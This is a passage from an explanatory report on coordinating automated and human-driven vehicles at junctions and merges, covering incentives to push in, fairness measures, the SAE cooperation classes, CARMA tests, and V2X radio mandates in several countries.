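A driver may stay outside because they distrust the system or have no way of communicating with it. But a driver can also gain by refusing. Under the strict rule for swapping, B can hold out for a larger share because no swap can happen without it. Under the looser rule, B can benefit from a deal between A and C without contributing. A driver may also push ahead, knowing that automated vehicles will brake to avoid a crash.

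*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* shows how a system can reward aggressive driving. In a simulation, two CAVs avoided a collision by slowing down for a driver who kept accelerating, but this also gave that driver priority.

Another human driver in the same simulation was more cautious than the software had predicted, so the software had a CAV accelerate and go through. The method therefore gave priority to a driver who pushed, but not to one who hesitated. This made sense for getting everyone through the junction, but it gave the cautious driver a reason to be less cautious next time.

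The simulated drivers could not learn this, so the experiment could not measure whether yielding encourages more pushing. Yielding may not have that effect, since the simulated human drivers in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* became more cooperative over repeated encounters.

Side payments can make pushing less attractive. B's time until it clears the point costs 12 cents if the vehicles go in the order C, B, A, but only 4 cents if B pushes to the front and the others yield. B therefore needs a payment of at least 8 cents to make waiting worthwhile, assuming it loses the payment if it pushes.

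The earlier payment rules differ on whether B receives that much. The two under which a vehicle owns its place pay B 9 and 13 cents, while the two under which it has no prior claim to a place pay B 3 and 6 cents. A driver can be better off pushing in even under a rule that satisfies the Shapley axioms.

This calculation leaves out the danger and discomfort of pushing, which deter many drivers. It also assumes that the driver can receive payments. A human driver with no account chooses between waiting without payment and pushing to gain 8 cents' worth of time.

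### Discouraging drivers from pushing in

If the same drivers meet repeatedly, they can retaliate against one who does not cooperate. Suppose B would receive 6 cents for waiting but pushes ahead instead, which leaves it 2 cents better off. The next time they meet, A and C could insist on the order of arrival. B's cost would then be 8 cents instead of 6, cancelling its earlier gain.

If A and C retaliate by insisting on the order of arrival, however, they give up the 10 cents they could save by letting B go first and cooperating with each other. They may also never meet B again. A company with many vehicles in the same town would have more reason to retaliate, because its other vehicles would benefit if B's driver learned to wait.

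Vehicles that share information could give drivers a reputation, so that a driver who pushes in at one junction faces consequences at the next. This would work only if a bad reputation led to worse treatment, but the adaptive method treats aggressive drivers better. If it kept its estimate of an aggressive driver for the next junction, that driver might get priority there without pushing in.

A reputation system could also punish drivers who are only slow to react. It would need several observations before it treated someone as aggressive, and it would have to track drivers from place to place, which raises privacy concerns.

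Automated vehicles could also yield less predictably. In the earlier two-vehicle example, a 27% chance that the CAV won't yield is enough to make yielding the human's better choice. If the crash penalty for each vehicle is 1,000 instead of 10, a 0.3% chance is enough. A little doubt may therefore deter a driver who understands the risk. But a driver who misjudges it could be killed, so a manufacturer could hardly justify letting a car refuse to brake when braking is the only way to avoid a crash.

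A safer limit would be for the CAV to always brake for a driver who has already entered the junction but, once the immediate danger has passed, to take its turn instead of also letting through the cars behind. Suppose bus C is about to cross when four cars try to push in, each taking two seconds. Yielding to all four costs the bus 64 cents, while yielding only to the first costs 16 cents. The first driver still gains by pushing in, but the other three cannot simply follow.

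Such a limit would still require a safe gap. If the second car is following too closely to stop, the bus has to yield again. Drivers might then learn to follow more closely, which would create another danger.

### Measures that count everyone

A fairness measure that includes outsiders starts with what every road user experiences, whether or not they belong to a coalition. The longest wait is easy to understand, and it doesn't hide one user's long delay as an average can. In the three-vehicle example, the longest wait is four seconds when vehicles go in order of arrival and six seconds in the order that minimizes total cost.

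A strict limit on the longest wait can greatly reduce the savings. If no vehicle may wait more than five seconds, the bus has to go last, because otherwise one of the cars would wait six seconds. The only improvement left is for A and B to swap, which saves 2 cents instead of 22.

The result also depends on whether the measure counts vehicles or people. Suppose A carries one person, B two and the bus eight, and everyone's time is worth 1 cent a second. Switching from the order of arrival to the cheapest order raises the average wait per vehicle from 2 to 3.3 seconds, but cuts the average wait per person from 3.3 to 1.3 seconds. Counting people could also include pedestrians and cyclists, whom a count of vehicles leaves out.

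The spread of delay can be misleading in a different way. The table gives several measures for the route-choice study, all in seconds. After the club forms, CAV 0 joins it to reduce its own losses, and later a human driver also switches routes. The study lists individual times for five of the ten CAVs: the three founders, CAV 0 and one other.

| | Before the club | Three founders switch | CAV 0 joins | Human driver switches |
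|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all ten CAVs | 48.3 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| Average, three founders | 58.7 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Longest time, five listed CAVs | 59 | 77 | 60 | 60 |
| Longest minus shortest, five listed CAVs | 32 | 25 | 7 | 8 |
| Largest individual loss, five listed CAVs | 0 | 50 | 26 | 27 |

The club makes traffic fairer if fairness means a smaller spread of travel times, although a system could also eliminate the spread by making every vehicle equally slow. The gap between the longest and shortest listed times falls from 32 to 25 seconds when the founders switch, and to 7 seconds when CAV 0 joins them. It shrinks largely because CAV 0, which had the shortest time, loses its advantage.

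The longest time correctly shows a problem when the club first forms, but it almost returns to its original level once CAV 0 joins. Only the largest individual loss shows that CAV 0 still takes nearly twice as long as it did at the start.

The measured loss for each vehicle can depend on the starting point used for comparison. CAV 0 had an unusually short journey before the club formed, and some people might think it was not entitled to keep that advantage. People disagree in the same way about whether a vehicle at a junction is entitled to its place in the order of arrival.

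Averages for separate groups can show whether one group gains at another's expense. The founders remain faster than they originally were throughout, while the average CAV ends up 11.6 seconds slower. A junction study could report the average delay, longest wait and largest loss separately for coalition members, other CAVs and human drivers. These separate figures would show a high average delay for human drivers even if they were a small minority, when an overall average is most likely to hide it.

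## Whether agreements between vehicles can be made binding

A driver who can save time by pushing in will wait only if pushing in would leave them worse off overall. Cooperative game theory assumes that an outside enforcer makes every agreement binding. On a road, the enforcer could be software the driver cannot override, a roadside controller, or a court that decides who pays for a crash.

### Four classes of cooperation

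SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), usually called J3216, gives engineers a common vocabulary for describing how far vehicles cooperate.

| Class | Name | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| A | Status sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see." |
| B | Intent sharing | "What I plan to do" |
| C | Agreement seeking | "Let's do this together." |
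| D | Prescriptive | "I will do as directed." |

The EU-funded project FAME publishes definitions from the 2021 edition. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) allows a human-driven car or even a pedestrian with a suitable device to take part in Class A. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) explains that neither can take part in Class D, because the device that receives the order does not control what the person does.

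Class C agreements are not binding, although Class C looks most like a cooperative game because vehicles propose plans and accept or reject them. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) allows a vehicle to depart from an agreed plan and requires every vehicle to drive competently whatever the others do, so an agreement lasts only while every party is willing to keep it. Class D comes closer to the binding agreement that the theory assumes, because it relies on an earlier understanding that a vehicle will obey certain commands in certain circumstances, rather than on the vehicle's willingness at the time.

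Treating all vehicles as one group requires Class D, because the coordinator's passing order is useless if vehicles ignore it. Paying vehicles to give way also requires Class D and a secure means of payment, because otherwise a vehicle could take the money and go first anyway. Letting vehicles choose their coalitions requires Class C while the coalitions form, and Class D if members must then keep to the plan.

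Methods that do not assume cooperation require the least from human drivers. The adaptive potential game needs only their positions and speeds, which is Class A. But it relies on the CAVs to carry out their part of a joint plan, so it needs something like Class D among them.

J3216 is an information report and does not require anyone to cooperate. SAE International says it does not mean to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

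### What the CARMA programme demonstrated

CARMA is a set of programs from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) that lets automated vehicles cooperate with one another and with roadside equipment. FHWA's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) at Stop-Controlled Intersections* describes a Class D version for junctions with stop signs. Vehicles broadcast their movements, a roadside computer calculates when each should stop and enter, and software in each vehicle adjusts its speed to match.

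FHWA first compared all four classes in simulation. The table shows how well traffic flowed at different volumes, presumably in vehicles per hour.

| Class | Highest volume with free flow | At 1,560 | At 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | Breakdown | Breakdown |
| B | 1,320 | Approaching unstable | Breakdown |
| C | 1,440 | Reasonably free | Approaching unstable |
| D | 1,440 | Reasonably free | Stable |

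Most of the improvement comes from sharing intentions, which raises the highest free-flowing volume by 83%. Seeking agreement adds another 9%. Following orders makes only a small difference, and only at the two highest volumes. If real traffic behaved like this, binding agreements would matter much less than reliable information about what others plan to do.

However, the simulated vehicles presumably did what they had announced. FHWA leaves mixed traffic, in which only some vehicles have the technology, to future work, so the comparison does not show how much of the Class B gain would remain if drivers did not do what they announced.

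FHWA then tested real vehicles on closed tracks, including pairs whose paths conflicted. The system met most of the test criteria and raised no safety concerns.

FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes a merge tested on a closed track. The tests used up to five partly automated vehicles, with three in the main scenario. Two formed a platoon, and the third, on the ramp, sent the leader a request to join. The leader accepted, and the third vehicle followed its planned path onto the main road.

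The vehicles joined only at the front or back of the platoon. FHWA has yet to test a merge into the middle, where another vehicle would have to open a gap. It estimates from simulations that the approach could raise throughput by up to 28% overall and up to 80% at a bottleneck. The vehicles may also need better lane-keeping and the ability to detect and avoid objects before they are tested on public roads.

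These tests show that vehicles with compatible software can make an agreement and carry it out. In the merging scenario, the leader always accepted, and no vehicle had an incentive to break the agreement afterwards.

### Radios and the rules for them

Vehicles from different makers can negotiate only if they have compatible radios. In January 2017, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed a standard requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radio in new light vehicles. NHTSA recognised that radio can reveal a vehicle around a corner, where cameras cannot see it, but later withdrew the proposal.

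The United States has since chosen one type of radio without requiring anyone to install it. The FCC (2024), the communications regulator, ordered road-safety messages to move from an older system, DSRC, to C-V2X, which uses mobile-phone technology. According to the FCC (2025), new licences for roadside units have covered only C-V2X since February 2025, and the remaining DSRC units must shut down on December 14, 2026.

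Congress has focused on funding. *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026), from the industry association ITS America, covers three bills that House committees approved in May 2026. The bills would let states spend more federal road money on digital infrastructure, but the summary lists no requirement for radios in cars. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, calls the path to a comprehensive federal framework for automated vehicles uncertain. NHTSA has also withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating these vehicles.

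China is moving towards requiring C-V2X units in cars, but carmakers do not have to install them now. In February 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a national standard for the units, *Technical requirements and test methods of vehicular information interactive systems* (2025). 范 (2026) reports in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, an article for a Chinese business newspaper, that 344,000 new passenger cars had C-V2X as standard in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of the market. China had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026.

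A draft Chinese rule would require new commercial coaches and trucks to have the radios, starting 25 months after it takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that officials had begun work on a mandatory standard for vehicles more generally.

According to 范, European policy has shifted from supporting only DSRC to allowing either DSRC or C-V2X, and Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X. European road operators have installed more than 2,000 compatible roadside stations, which send messages such as warnings of roadworks and hazards.

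India has proposed the broadest mandate for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. It would cover all newly manufactured two-wheelers, passenger vehicles and commercial vehicles from October 1, 2028, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* (2026). IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026) reported the draft in August.

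Much of this effort goes into warnings rather than agreements. A warning can alert a driver to an approaching truck, but it does not commit the truck to waiting. China's 2027 new-car safety ratings, for example, will test whether C-V2X alerts drivers to a crashed vehicle ahead or to one crossing from behind an obstruction.

It is not clear whether any commercial robotaxi negotiates passing order with another maker's vehicles. The US rules described above do not require it, and a robotaxi can react to other traffic using only its own sensors. In the Tongji field test, two automated cars running the same start-up's software got stuck at a junction with a human driver. This is a small piece of evidence that cars from rival companies, which run different software, are unlikely to settle who goes first without a shared method.

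### Roadside controllers and reserved lanes

A roadside controller is the most direct way to make a passing order binding, at least for CAVs. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) outlines a controller that prescribes the order at a merge. The document is a five-page concept with a procedure for virtual and test-track trials, so engineers still have to work out much of what the controller would need on public roads.

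A controller can use traffic lights to include human drivers in the order. It cannot command them by radio, but they already have a legal duty to obey a red light. Using lights would make the order somewhat less flexible, because a light has to stay green long enough for people to react, while a controller could give CAVs a new order every few seconds.

Keeping human drivers out of a lane or zone would avoid the problem. If every vehicle there follows orders, the coordinator can use the methods designed for CAVs alone. USDOT (2021) describes research on cooperative automation in a simulated managed lane and on the I-95 Express Lanes in Virginia. The drivers in that research still had to steer and stay alert, so the vehicles were far from being fully under a controller's command.

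A reserved lane also takes space from everyone else. Suppose traffic is spread evenly across a three-lane road, and one lane is then reserved for 4% of vehicles. Each of the other two lanes would have to carry 44% more traffic. The lanes would be equally full only when a third of vehicles qualified, or a somewhat larger share if CAVs could drive closer together. CAVs would also still have to cross ordinary traffic to enter and leave the lane, so some conflict points would move instead of disappearing. Reserved lanes suit motorways and closed sites better than city junctions, where they would keep crossing other people's paths.

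### Fines, records and liability

Fines could make drivers keep agreements out of self-interest. In the earlier example with two cars and a bus, car B saves 8 cents' worth of time by pushing to the front. If the authorities catch one violation in 100, any fine above $8 makes pushing in cost more, on average, than it saves. A driver who is late for a flight may gain much more than 8 cents, but ordinary traffic fines are also much higher than $8.

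It is harder to prove whose turn it was. A witness cannot see a passing order that exists only in radio messages, and the controller may have changed it two seconds before the violation. Vehicles and roadside units would have to keep records that match, showing what each vehicle agreed to, when it received the order and how it moved. A driver without a radio never received the order, so fining them for breaking it would be unfair.

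Records could influence manufacturers more than individual drivers. A company whose software often broke agreements would face similar claims from many junctions, and could fix the fault in its whole fleet. One of the House bills that ITS America summarises would require developers of autonomous trucks to prepare a safety case, and includes crash reporting, which would help to assign blame after a collision. But crash reports would not cover most broken agreements, because these usually just delay someone.

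Liability cannot replace a safety margin either. Under the Class C definition, a vehicle must drive competently even if another vehicle breaks its agreement, so it has to leave enough room to stop. Leaving that room uses up some of the time the agreement was meant to save.

### Advice to human drivers

Human drivers could still follow a coordinator's plan voluntarily if a display told them what speed to drive. In the field test of *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, the only driver who received such advice considered ignoring it but then followed it.

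A single run with one driver provides almost no evidence of how many people would comply. Even if only one driver in 20 followed such advice, there would be a 5% chance that the one driver tested would follow it. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of drivers comply, researchers would need to see about 59 drivers in a row follow the advice.

The driver also had a good reason to slow down without the advice, because other vehicles were approaching fast. A more useful test would advise some drivers to wait when they could safely go first, and compare them with drivers who see no advice. It would also repeat the advice over weeks, since people may follow a new device at first and then start to ignore it.

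### False and missing messages

All these measures depend on messages that may be wrong. Owners could misstate the value of their time or their car's position, for example by reporting that the car is closer to the junction than it is. A faulty sensor could also give a wrong position. Other vehicles can use their cameras to check a reported position, but not a reported intention.

A missing message can be just as dangerous, because a coordinator that receives no message from an approach cannot distinguish an empty road from one with a car that has no radio. It needs its own sensors or has to leave room for a vehicle it cannot detect.

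### Mandates or decades of mixed traffic

Supporters of mandates argue that voluntary installation has failed because a radio is of little use to its buyer while few other cars have one, and that regulation can remove this obstacle. Without a mandate, carmakers prefer to spend money on features that sell. Fan Ju, an executive at a Chinese supplier of C-V2X equipment, said that some manufacturers think large screens attract more buyers, even though the radios now cost very little to fit. Fan Ju expects new policies to bring explosive growth. The supplier would profit from a mandate, but the argument about incentives holds regardless.

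Vehicles are replaced slowly, which supports the view that traffic will stay mixed for decades. If a country required radios in all new vehicles from October 2028 and replaced 5% of its vehicles each year, half would have radios in 2038 and 90% in 2046. If those vehicles were spread evenly through traffic, the chance that three vehicles meeting at a junction all had radios would be about 13% in 2038 and 73% in 2046. For eight vehicles, as in the Tongji trials, it would be only 43% in 2046.

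Retrofitting could shorten the wait, and some benefits need only two equipped vehicles. But adding a radio does not automate a vehicle. Under a mandate like India's, a new motorcycle would broadcast its position, and its rider could still ignore any passing order. Mandates could therefore make Class A cooperation common well before Class D is possible for most vehicles. This would help coordinators predict human drivers but would not bind those drivers to an agreement.
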